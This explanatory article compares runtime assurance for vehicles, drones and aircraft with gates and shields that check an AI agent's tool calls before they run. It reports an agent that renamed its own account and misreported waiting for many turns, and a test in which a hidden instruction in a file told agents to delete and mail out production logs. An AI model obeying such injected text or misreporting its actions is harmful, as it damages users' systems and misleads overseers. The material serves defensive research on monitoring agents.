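# Recovery margins in vehicles and checks before irreversible AI actions

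## What are runtime assurance and pre-execution gating?

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller whose safety nobody has proved. A monitor watches the controller while the vehicle or machine runs, and switches to a simpler, verified fallback while there is still time to avoid harm. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, road vehicles, drones, spacecraft and robot arms. Pre-execution gating is a newer practice from software. A language model working as an agent proposes an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and a gate allows, blocks or changes the action before it runs. In both designs, a trusted component checks the decisions of an untrusted one. A vehicle's monitor can still step in after it has let a command through, but a gate may be unable to stop an email it has already allowed.

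### The Simplex architecture

The classic pattern for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, presents a small example in which one drone follows another along a line and must always stay at least a fixed distance away.

The follower's main controller can be of any kind, including a neural network. The fallback brakes at a constant rate until the follower reaches a minimum speed. The leader never flies slower than this, so the follower can then no longer gain on it. The monitor measures the gap at short intervals and leaves the main controller in charge while the gap is larger than the most it could shrink during braking. When the gap falls to that distance, the monitor switches to the fallback, and it can return control to the main controller once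 the gap has widened again.

Papers name these parts differently. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, uses the terms advanced controller, baseline controller and decision module. Only the last two need certification before use.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on the field, gives the general argument for safety, which proceeds one step at a time. In the drone's case, suppose that braking would work from its present state. The monitor computes the state that the main controller's proposed command would lead to and checks whether braking would still work from there. If it would, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the monitor brakes now, and since braking works from the present state, it will still work from the next one. Either way, the drone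 can still brake from its next state, so the same reasoning covers the step after that.

### Where the design came from

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Simplex in the 1990s to upgrade the software of factories and defence systems without shutting them down. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that never adopted a process improvement that had worked in a pilot. The last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to try again.

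The usual protection was to run the same program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this didn't make upgrades easier. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the other copies outvoted them. If they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the system failed. Sha and his colleagues instead let the old and new controllers give different outputs, as long as both kept the controlled system within stated limits. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples without constant correction. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bug they liked, but their changes could only improve the balancing, not worsen it.

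In 2001 Sha turned the design into a general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha illustrates the principle with sorting a list, an example he repeats in a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Bubble sort is slow, but a programmer can prove it correct. Suppose there is also a fast sorting program that nobody can verify. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program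 contains.

It is easy to check whether a list has been sorted correctly, but there is no general way to tell whether a given rudder command is correct. Sha's solution is to execute the command as long as it leads to a state the simple controller can still stabilise. He gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller is complex and new, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one could take over. The sorting wrapper checks whether an output is correct before anyone uses it, while Simplex checks whether the simple controller could recover from the state the output leads to. Gates for AI agents are closer to the sorting wrapper, but they have no similarly quick test of correctness for most of what agents do.

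### Why it suits learned controllers

Nobody writes a neural network line by line to meet a specification, and it is hard to prove things about a large one. Under Simplex, the safety proof can leave the network out. Slagel and colleagues verified the general scheme with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof has three obligations. First, the system must start in a safe state. Second, the system must stay safe while the unverified controller flies under the monitor, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the fallback must be able to handle the current state. Third, from any such state, the fallback must keep the system safe.

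Just one of these obligations involves the unverified controller, and it depends only on physical limits: how fast the drones can fly and how long the monitor may wait between measurements. The proof assumes these limits hold, so it no longer applies if a gust pushes the follower past its assumed top speed.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification each time they retrain or replace the controller. This practical advantage has grown with machine learning. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the design as separating capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the skill, but it can move the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold. Both NASA and ASTM,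 a standards body, have published guidance on using runtime assurance in aircraft. A bad controller under a sound monitor is safe but close to useless, since the fallback would fly most of the time.

The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic ground-avoidance system, whose monitor worked without a model of why the pilot had stopped flying, then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

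### Safe and already lost

The safe set contains every state in which no harm has occurred. The recoverable set is the part of the safe set, usually smaller than the whole, from which the fallback can keep the system safe. States that are safe but not recoverable are dangerous because the fallback can no longer keep the system in the safe set, even though no harm has occurred yet.

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing, so its state is in the safe set, but it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds and no brake can prevent the crash. A "state" here includes speed as well as position, so a car parked at the same spot is in no danger. Inertia keeps a moving mass going for a while whatever the controls do, so *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set to give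 the fallback enough time to act.

The recoverable set also depends on the fallback. Better brakes enlarge it, and so might a fallback that can steer. A monitor therefore has to guard the edge of the recoverable set, because at the edge of the safe set it would arrive too late. (Terms vary here as well. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for the smaller one.)

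The recovery margin is the time, distance or number of steps left before the system leaves the recoverable set. Its size depends on speed, braking power and the monitor's own delays. In 1995, Sha and colleagues described a related measure, the "safety margin". For step-by-step systems, they defined it as the smallest number of hazardous states that a system must pass through between normal operation and an accident. Their example of such an intermediate state is the child-proof cap on a medicine bottle, which must be pushed down before it will turn. This definition also works for software, where there is often no distance to measure.

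### Agents, tool calls and effects

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. The model only produces text, so to act, it writes a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something like read a file, run a command, or send a message. The program around the model executes the call, which may have an effect, meaning a change outside the model, such as a deleted file or a message in somebody's inbox. The program then adds the result, such as a confirmation or an error, to what the model reads next, and the model chooses its next action.

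An agent can be wrong about what its actions have done. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions by the agent. The damage came from the renamed account and the misdirected message, which were the only changes outside the agent itself. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account's old name.

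Many agent programs place a gate between a tool call and its execution. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports gates in widely used products, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Some gates compare the call with a list of permitted operations or check its format, and others ask a person for approval. *SiLR* (2026), which covers agents that operate critical infrastructure, states the premise behind such gates in terms familiar to vehicle engineers: the system starts inside the safe set, and the gate has to keep it there.

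### One email, from proposal to inbox

*APPA* (2026) presents a system for controlling where agents send information. One of its test tasks tells an agent to read two internal files about a merger, one from human resources and one from finance, combine the project codes in them, and email the result to the chief financial officer with a copy to the head of accounting. The test's rules allow the chief financial officer, but not the head of accounting, to receive the codes.

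The agent reads the files through tool calls that return text and change nothing. It then writes a tool call to send an email, with two recipients, a subject and a body. The email is still only a proposal, held as text inside the agent's program. The gate checks the call at this point and can let it pass, stop it, or remove the head of accounting and pass the rest. If the call passes, the mail tool hands the message to a mail server, the server delivers it to the recipient's mailbox, and the agent reads a confirmation. The agent may read too much into that confirmation, because a server can accept a message that never arrives. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of the authority that agents hold, lists submitting a message and delivering it to a mailbox as separate outcomes.

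Somewhere along this path the effect commits, meaning that it becomes final or visible outside the system that could withdraw it. Chen and colleagues say an external effect commits when the program dispatches it to a service, a user or a network address. By that definition, the email commits when the mail tool hands it to the server, before the financial officer has opened it and perhaps before it has reached the inbox. A company that runs its own mail server and can pull messages out of the queue could reasonably place the commit a little later, because it can still take the message back after the handoff.

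A gate has to act before the commit, and several designs from 2026 place it as close to the commit as they can. An approval can lapse after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it, so *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) places its gate directly before the component that makes the effect durable. The log entry "Alice approved" does not identify which version of a document Alice saw, so *Guarded Commits* (2026) compares the recorded approval with the pending action at the commit itself.

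A vehicle's monitor can allow a bad command and still recover, but none of these gates can. Sha's rule allows a doubtful command as long as the next state is recoverable, which works because one command lasts a fraction of a second and moves a drone only slightly. An email, however, goes from unsent to sent in one step. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into classes by how far someone can reverse them. For an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody can fully undo with the means and authority available, the effect is complete as soon as the action runs, so a gate needs something other than a switch to a fallback.

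## How much time does a vehicle's monitor need before it must switch?

A monitor must detect danger and hand over control early enough for the fallback to finish its manoeuvre before harm occurs. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) split this condition into two parts. An engineer has to prove that the monitor samples the vehicle's state often enough and that the fallback brings the risk back down within a bounded time.

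*RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, applies the same condition to recorded runs. It marks when detection happened and when recovery finished, then looks for limits the plant broke in between. A run counts as infeasible if the plant broke the limit that recovery should have protected, and as unsafe if the recovery led the plant to break another limit. For example, if a car braked in time to avoid a wall but a lorry then hit it from behind, the run would count as unsafe.

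### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 4 seconds to stop and covers 40 metres on the way, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. If sensing, deciding and applying the brakes take 0.3 seconds in total, the car covers another 6 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor must act by the time the wall is 46 metres away. If the wall is 100 metres away, the recovery margin is 54 metres, or 2.7 seconds at the present speed.

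At 46 metres from the wall, the car would hit it in 2.3 seconds if it kept its speed. The rescue takes 4.3 seconds and still succeeds, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. An engineer therefore has to calculate the time to harm along the path the car follows once the fallback takes over. Calculating it at the present speed is safe but wasteful, because the monitor would then have to act 86 metres from the wall.

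The calculation so far assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. An unverified controller might instead accelerate until the brakes engage. If the car can gain 3 m/s every second, the required distance rises from 46 metres to 49.8. Almost all of the increase comes from braking from a higher speed, since the car travels only 14 centimetres farther during the delay. The table gives the distance at which the monitor must act for three speeds and two delays.

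| Speed | Braking alone | 0.3 s delay, steady speed | 0.3 s delay, accelerating | 1 s delay, steady speed | 1 s delay, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 13 m | 15.0 m | 20 m | 28.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 46 m | 49.8 m | 60 m | 74.4 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 99 m | 104.6 m | 120 m | 140.4 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance but only doubles the distance lost to a delay at steady speed. A slow reaction therefore accounts for a larger share of a slow vehicle's stopping distance. Ignoring the worst case can also be dangerous. With a one-second delay at 20 m/s, a monitor that assumed a steady speed would act 60 metres from the wall. If the controller then accelerated for that second, the car would hit the wall at 12 m/s.

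### The trigger set

A monitor needs its own boundary inside the recoverable set. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a paper on learned controllers in mobile phone networks, calls the states within this boundary the trigger set. The monitor does not intervene while the system is in the trigger set, and switches to the fallback when the system leaves it. For the car at 20 m/s with a 0.3-second delay, the safe set ends at the wall, the recoverable set ends 40 metres before it, and the trigger set ends 49.8 metres before it.

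The gap between the trigger set and the edge of the recoverable set must be wide enough that the system is still recoverable when the fallback takes over, however badly the controller behaves during the delay. Sensor noise uses up the same gap. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to let the monitor tolerate larger readings before it trips, which leaves less room for delay. Al-Eryani says that confusing the recoverable set with the safe set is a common error in applied work.

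The fallback also needs enough control authority, which is how strongly it can act on the system. Al-Eryani requires it to have more than the controller it replaces, because otherwise it could not undo that controller's actions. In the phone network, the state is how far each cell's load has drifted from its target, and in one of the two simulated networks a drift can grow by about 8 percent per step if nothing counteracts it. A fallback strong enough to cancel that growth at the safe limit can hold the load there indefinitely, so the recoverable set is as large as the safe set. A weaker fallback has to start before the load reaches the limit. A car can't be held at the wall like this, because brakes act on its speed and it keeps moving while they work.

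### Looking two intervals ahead

Most monitors check the state only at fixed intervals, so they must allow for what could happen between checks. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), the monitor switches to the fallback if any possible sequence of commands could bring the robot to an unsafe state within the next two intervals.

The monitor looks two of its check intervals ahead. If it looked only one ahead, a check could pass and the robot could already be at the edge by the next one. The fallback also runs on a schedule, so it might not run for up to another interval. When a two-interval check passes, at least one full interval of safety remains at the next check, and the fallback is certain to run within it. In the paper's sample code, the unverified controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the fallback every 60 and the monitor every 150, so the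 monitor looks 300 milliseconds ahead.

Desai and colleagues require that the fallback can keep the robot inside the region they call safe, wherever in that region it starts, so the region is already a recoverable set. The monitor gives control back only once the robot is in a smaller region, where no commands could take it out of the larger one within two intervals. This prevents control from switching back and forth at the boundary. Longer intervals move both boundaries farther from the obstacles, so the slower fallback controls the robot in more of the space.

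The same rule works for quantities other than distance. To keep a drone from running out of power, the monitor takes the present charge and subtracts the most that any commands could drain in two intervals. If the remaining charge might not be enough to land from the drone's greatest height, the fallback lands the drone.

Desai and colleagues timed a drone on a test course. It took 10 seconds under the unverified controller alone, which could hit obstacles, 24 seconds under the fallback alone, and 14 seconds with the monitor choosing between them. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the fallback averted 109 potential failures, and the unverified controller flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time.

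The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched to the fallback, but the computer did not run it in time. Roughly a quarter of the necessary rescues therefore came too late. The proof is sound, but it assumes that each program runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating-system timers used in the test do not guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would have prevented the crashes.

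### Barrier certificates

Computing every reachable state during operation can take too long. Engineers can do much of the work beforehand by finding a barrier certificate, a function of the vehicle's state that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. They must prove that wherever the function is zero, the fallback keeps it from becoming negative. The monitor then only needs to evaluate the function at each step and switch when it drops to a small positive threshold.

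Hobbs and colleagues derive such a function for a vehicle approaching an obstacle. For the car above, it is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. The threshold has to cover how far the function falls during the delay. At a steady 20 m/s, the function falls by 20 metres per second. If the car accelerates by 3 m/s every second, it initially falls by 32 metres per second, because the braking distance grows while the wall gets closer. Over 0.3 seconds the function falls by 9.8 metres, the same allowance as in the table. At 30 m/s the allowance would be 14.6 metres, so a single threshold that is safe at every speed makes the monitor switch earlier than necessary at low speeds.

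*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) converts such certificates into time limits. Before deployment, it calculates how long a control decision stays valid. The onboard scheduler can then allow for slow computation without a model of the vehicle's motion.

Finding a barrier certificate for a complicated vehicle is hard, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the sets found offline may be much smaller than the largest possible one. Researchers have therefore begun to learn certificates from data, but a learned certificate may stop holding when conditions change. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) adds a second check, which compares the certificate with how the system moves. One test used a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements.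 When the check raises an alarm, the robot sets its motion command to zero and locks its joints, which leaves its task unfinished. Without the check, 83 of 180 runs with faults left the safe set. The check raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

### Stored plans in place of a verified fallback

A monitor can also test whether a state is safe by simulating the fallback from it. Hobbs and colleagues show that a finite simulation is enough if the simulated path stays safe throughout and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest or an aircraft flying in a holding circle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to remove the need for a verified fallback.

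At every step, the main controller proposes one command, and a second controller extends it into a plan that should end somewhere permanently safe. Neither controller is verified. The monitor simulates the plan and, if it passes, stores it and executes its first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the last plan that passed. As long as the vehicle starts with a safe plan, it always has a safe one to follow, however bad the two controllers are. Engineers have to trust only the monitor and the model it uses for the simulation.

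In the first case study, robots start at rest around a circle and have to swap sides without colliding. Their starting plan is to stay where they are. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposed plans, and all the robots reached their targets. They stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot version with sensor errors or disturbances, the monitor had to check a range of possible motions rather than a single one. This took about 2 milliseconds, and the robots needed a new command only every 300 milliseconds.

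The second study simulates F-16s flying toward each other across a circle. Neural networks, compressed from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, choose the evasive turns. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other (under 500 feet counts as a near collision). Under Black-Box Simplex, with a separation limit of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and so interfered less with their direct routes. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

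The six inches to spare came from a simulation, where the monitor's model and the simulated aircraft obeyed the same equations. Real aircraft would need a larger limit to cover the model's errors. Computing speed is another obstacle. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the monitor chose new commands every two seconds. If it simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions. If a check finished late, the aircraft would follow the stored plan, which would keep them safe but slow their progress toward their destinations.

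### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a simulating monitor in its F-16s since autumn 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up. It predicts the path this manoeuvre would take from the aircraft's present state, so the last moment to act is when that path would only just clear the ground.

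Acting that late also limits needless interventions. Fighter pilots often deliberately fly low and dive steeply, and a system that reacted to low altitude alone would keep interrupting them. By projecting the recovery, the system can distinguish a low aircraft in level flight, which can still pull up easily, from a much higher one in a steep dive, which may have little time left to recover. Hobbs and colleagues list freedom from nuisance activations among the properties that matter in runtime assurance, and discuss whether the operator should be able to turn the system off.

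In the F-16 rescue of May 2016, the diving aircraft lost an average of over 900 feet per second. The instructor first called for a recovery at 12,500 feet. A cockpit warning sounded just above 11,000 feet, and the instructor called again at 11,000 and at 9,000, but the pilot, the only person who could act on these warnings, was unconscious. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. At that rate of descent, a takeover three or four seconds later would have been too late.

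### What the margin depends on

All of these methods predict motion, so they need a model of how the vehicle moves and a bound on how far disturbances can push it off course. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured how much an imperfect model hurts performance. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within a metre of its path, and its monitor made a decision every 0.05 seconds. They imitated a fault by reversing the unverified controller's steering.

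In 4,000 simulated runs using the same equations as the safety proof, looking one step ahead always kept the robot within the limit. On the real robot, the same setting let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. Looking ten steps ahead still led to three breaches, and only fifteen steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within the limit in every configuration. The monitor's computing time averaged 0.03 milliseconds and never exceeded 4.2 milliseconds, so a faster computer would not have helped. The equations left out wheel slip, slow actuators and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues found the fifteen-step look-ahead by experiment, so their proof does not establish that it would be enough on ice, for example.

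The monitor also needs a current estimate of the vehicle's state. In Al-Eryani's simulated phone network, the monitor estimates the load from a series of recent measurements, so the estimate is a few steps old. During an attack, the load stayed at or below 58 percent of the limit when the monitor projected this estimate forward to the present, but reached more than 18 times the limit when it didn't.

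The attack used false readings that fitted two different states of the network, one safe and one unsafe. Al-Eryani also ran it against a monitor that accepted whichever state the adversary preferred. The load appeared to shrink to this monitor, while the true load passed the limit at the sixteenth step and rose to nearly 53 times the limit. The monitor never tripped in the 30 steps. Al-Eryani proves when a monitor that waits for the system to leave the trigger set can withstand this attack. The monitor must be able to reconstruct the state even after losing any set of measurement channels twice as large as the set the adversary controls. The factor of two arises because the adversary can falsify its own channels in a way that makes an equal number of uncompromised ones look corrupt. The proof assumes measurements without noise.

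A more cautious monitor does not need this condition. It checks every state that fits the readings and switches if any of them lies outside the trigger set. It remains safe as long as the true state is among those it checks, but an adversary can force the fallback to take over at any time.

Even a monitor with perfect information depends on its fallback. Al-Eryani tested this by having an adversary's phones place real calls in one cell, so the monitor's load readings were accurate. The system stayed safe with up to two extra sessions per time step and failed at five. The monitor switched to the fallback when it should have, but the fallback could not shed load fast enough. A margin computed for a disturbance of one size therefore does not guarantee safety against a larger one.

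### The cost of switching too soon

A monitor that guards against the worst possible commands will often interrupt a controller that was about to correct itself. Shojaei (2026) objects that a monitor that trips at the first breach suppresses controllers that would have recovered. This objection is fair when the first breach does no harm. A delivery robot that drifts slightly off its line and is already steering back gains nothing from a forced stop, and will finish late because of it.

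*RESCUE* (2026) compares what happens if a robot continues after an alarm with what happens if a scripted recovery takes over. By this standard, an alarm is useful only if intervening can still work and would do more good than harm. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on how common failures are and how often the monitor raises false alarms. The experiments cannot show how cautious a vehicle's monitor should be, because all 262 failures were simulated robots running out of time on a task, which is much more acceptable than a crash.

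The monitor usually can't determine whether a controller would have recovered on its own. The safety proof holds whatever the controller does next, so a monitor that waited for the controller to correct itself would need evidence about a component nobody has verified. Engineers can instead let the monitor wait longer by using a stronger fallback, a more accurate model or a shorter delay. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery mode and leaves the main controller's commands unaltered as long as a certified switch remains possible. The robot can then operate close to its limits, but the monitor must still step in at the last point from which recovery is certain, even if the controller would have turned back a moment later.

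## What changes when a single action can cause the harm?

A monitor that reads only a vehicle's state works because the vehicle cannot move far between two checks. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple calculation of when to switch to the fallback for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. In the paper's simulations, the edge of the recoverable set is 0.681 metres from the path. The robot's top speed is 1 metre per second and the control period is 0.05 seconds, so the robot can drift at most 0.05 metres before the next check, whatever the unverified controller commands. The monitor therefore switches to the fallback at 0.631 metres.

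The general form of Jäger and colleagues' design predicts the next state from each proposed command, but they subtracted the five centimetres instead to avoid running a simulation on the robot. The subtraction covers only the movement between checks, so it does not correct errors in the computed edge. On a track with sharp turns that the simulations had not covered, the robot strayed 0.936 metres, which was within the one-metre limit but well past the edge.

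### From the state to the pair of state and action

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that spends money. Suppose a company will tolerate a $500 loss and its payment system caps each purchase at $20. A monitor that reads only the running total can let the agent keep buying until the total passes $480. Without the cap, one purchase might cost $600. The buffer would have to be more than the $500 limit, so the monitor would have to stop the agent before its first purchase.

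An agent with permission to delete a database is always one call away from causing harm. A monitor that reads only the state gets the same reading whether the agent is about to look up a record or delete everything, so it must either block both, which makes the agent useless, or allow both, which leaves the database unprotected. The check therefore has to cover the proposed action as well as the state.

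In symbols, let x be the current state, a an action, A the set of all actions the controller could take, and R the recoverable set. Let F(x, a) be the set of states the system might be in at the next check if a runs in x. A monitor that reads only the state can leave the controller in charge when

F(x, a) ⊆ R for every a in A.

A gate that reads both the state and the proposed action can let that action run when

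F(x, a) ⊆ R for this a.

The states that meet the first condition form the trigger set. Inside it, the second condition holds for every action, so the monitor does not need to read the action. The robot's trigger set extends to 0.631 metres and covers most of its recoverable set. The agent's trigger set is empty because deleting the database leads out of R from every x. The vehicle rule is therefore the special case of the gate's rule in which no single action can cross the buffer.

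Engineers can check the vehicle condition without knowing the controller's code, but they must know the set of all commands the controller can issue. A drone's motors limit this set. If an agent can run any shell command, the set includes wiping the disk, so a worst-case calculation fails at the first step. Desai and colleagues mention that engineers could narrow the set to the commands the controller actually issues, but the controller would then no longer be a black box.

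The state x also has to contain more for an agent than for a vehicle, where it holds position and speed. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives the example of the call delete_user(7731). The call's text is harmless, but it does damage because the user had authorised only a demonstration and the instruction to delete came from an untrusted source. A gate therefore needs a record of what the user authorised and where each instruction came from, neither of which appears in the call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a narrower gate that is already practical, made of short Python rules that read a call's arguments together with the current contents of the database.

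### Margins counted in steps

An agent can delete a database in one call only if it already has permission. If it must first gain write access, the harm is at least two calls away. This gives the agent a recovery margin again, counted in steps, much like the hazardous states that Sha and his colleagues counted in 1995. While the margin is two or more, no single call can cause the harm, so a monitor that reads only the state can let any call run and then check the state again. When the margin falls to one, the monitor must either stop the agent or start reading its actions.

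This margin lasts only while the agent can work without the permission. An agent that edits live files needs write access while it works, and any call it makes during that time could cause the harm. The count also holds only if calls run one at a time. If an agent requests two calls together and its program runs both before anyone checks the state, they use up a margin of two in a single turn.

A monitor may have to predict several steps ahead to detect that the margin is shrinking. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on simulated cars whose planner gave faulty orders, such as skipping a required checkpoint or taking a route that used too much of the fuel budget. Monitors that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults. Tsai and Hariri built a monitor that predicts the outcome of each order and rejects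 it if the car could no longer complete its trip safely.

About 44 percent of trips succeeded without a monitor, 52 percent with a monitor that looked one step ahead, and 72 percent with one that looked four steps ahead. Looking further ahead added almost nothing. In all 30 failed trips that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the monitor had switched to the fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane, but the fallback could not prevent the failure.

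### A risk bound for any controller

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, extend this step-by-step reasoning to probabilities. They treat the language model as an unknown controller that will be replaced within months and look for a limit on the risk that applies to every replacement.

An agent's state is its whole transcript, which keeps growing. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few predicates, yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent has write access or is inside a protected directory. Four predicates give at most 16 combinations. The actions are a short list of tool-call types. If the harm depends on an argument, such as a file path, the engineer has to split the type by that argument or add a predicate for it.

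A state is unsafe if a harmful, irreversible call has run. Unsafe states are absorbing, so no later action leads out of them. One action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is safe from every state in which harm has not yet occurred, which makes the recoverable set as large as the safe set. Their gate, which they call a shield, is a table of the actions it permits in each state, which always include HALT.

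To calculate the risk, they consider the worst controller that obeys the table. Let V(k, x) be the highest probability with which any such controller could cause harm within k calls, starting from state x. With no calls left, V(0, x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. In an unsafe state it stays at 1, and after HALT it stays at 0. Everywhere else,

V(k, x) = the maximum, over permitted actions a, of Σ P(y | x, a) · V(k − 1, y).

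P(y | x, a) is the probability that action a takes the system from x to y, and the sum is over every possible next state y. The calculation, known as value iteration, starts from zero calls and works up to the length of the task. At each state, it uses the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm.

Suppose harm takes two successful calls, and each call has a 0.12 probability of failing and changing nothing. From the start, the risk of harm is 0 within one call, 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77, within two, and about 0.96 within three. The margin in steps is the smallest number of calls for which the risk is above zero, and the later values show how quickly a controller aiming for harm could use up that margin. If the shield blocks the first of the two calls, the risk stays at zero however long the task lasts.

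### Estimating the risk from logs

The probabilities P are usually unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of ordinary runs. They fix the number of observations for each state-action pair before looking at the logs, so that the sample size can't depend on the outcomes they are trying to measure. They then put a range around each estimate to allow for sampling error, and run the calculation with the most harmful probabilities in that range. For example, suppose a system has 96 state-action pairs, and one of them has two possible outcomes and 4,000 observations. At 95 percent confidence, the calculation sets the probability of that pair's worse outcome about 3 percentage points above its frequency in the logs.

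If a pair has too few observations, the calculation uses the worst outcome the engineer has listed for it. The shield can therefore block a dangerous action that nobody has tried, even if the logs contain no accidents. But the guarantee holds only if the engineer has listed every possible outcome of each call.

An algorithm builds the shield by first permitting every action, then removing actions one at a time until the calculated risk is within a chosen budget. It gives preference to removals that leave the task possible. The final calculated risk is the certificate. With 95 percent confidence, every controller that obeys the shield has at most that probability of causing harm during the task. A company can replace the model without collecting new logs, as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same.

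Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. The controller had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner without entering a block of nine unsafe cells in the middle, and 16 percent of moves slipped. Without a shield, the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block. With a shield built from 12,000 logged runs, the certified risk was 0.072, below the allowed limit of 0.10, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. They repeated the test on 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

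The certificate was sound in these tests but about eight times too pessimistic, which made the shield more restrictive. The shield forbade half of all state-action pairs, whereas one that used every observation in the logs would have forbidden a quarter. With ten times as many runs, the certified risk for the same shield fell to 0.023.

### Seven controllers in a file system

The second test used a simulated file system with six actions: read, write, delete, send, HALT and chmod, a command that changes file permissions. The agent had to change a production file after obtaining confirmation. It could cause harm in two ways, each of which took two calls. It could use chmod to get into production before confirmation and then write or delete there, or it could delete something elsewhere and then send a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either.

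A simpler method that took the logged frequencies as exact gave both harmful routes a probability of zero. It therefore certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversary caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade about four of the 96 state-action pairs, and the adversary never succeeded. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten observations was just as safe but ruled out 80 percent of the 96 pairs.

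Seven controllers then ran behind the shield for 150 episodes each: the scripted agent, and Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings of randomness. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. None of the 1,050 episodes with the shield ended in harm, while the harm rate without it ranged from zero to 84.7 percent across controllers. For any one controller, 150 episodes without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of up to 2 percent.

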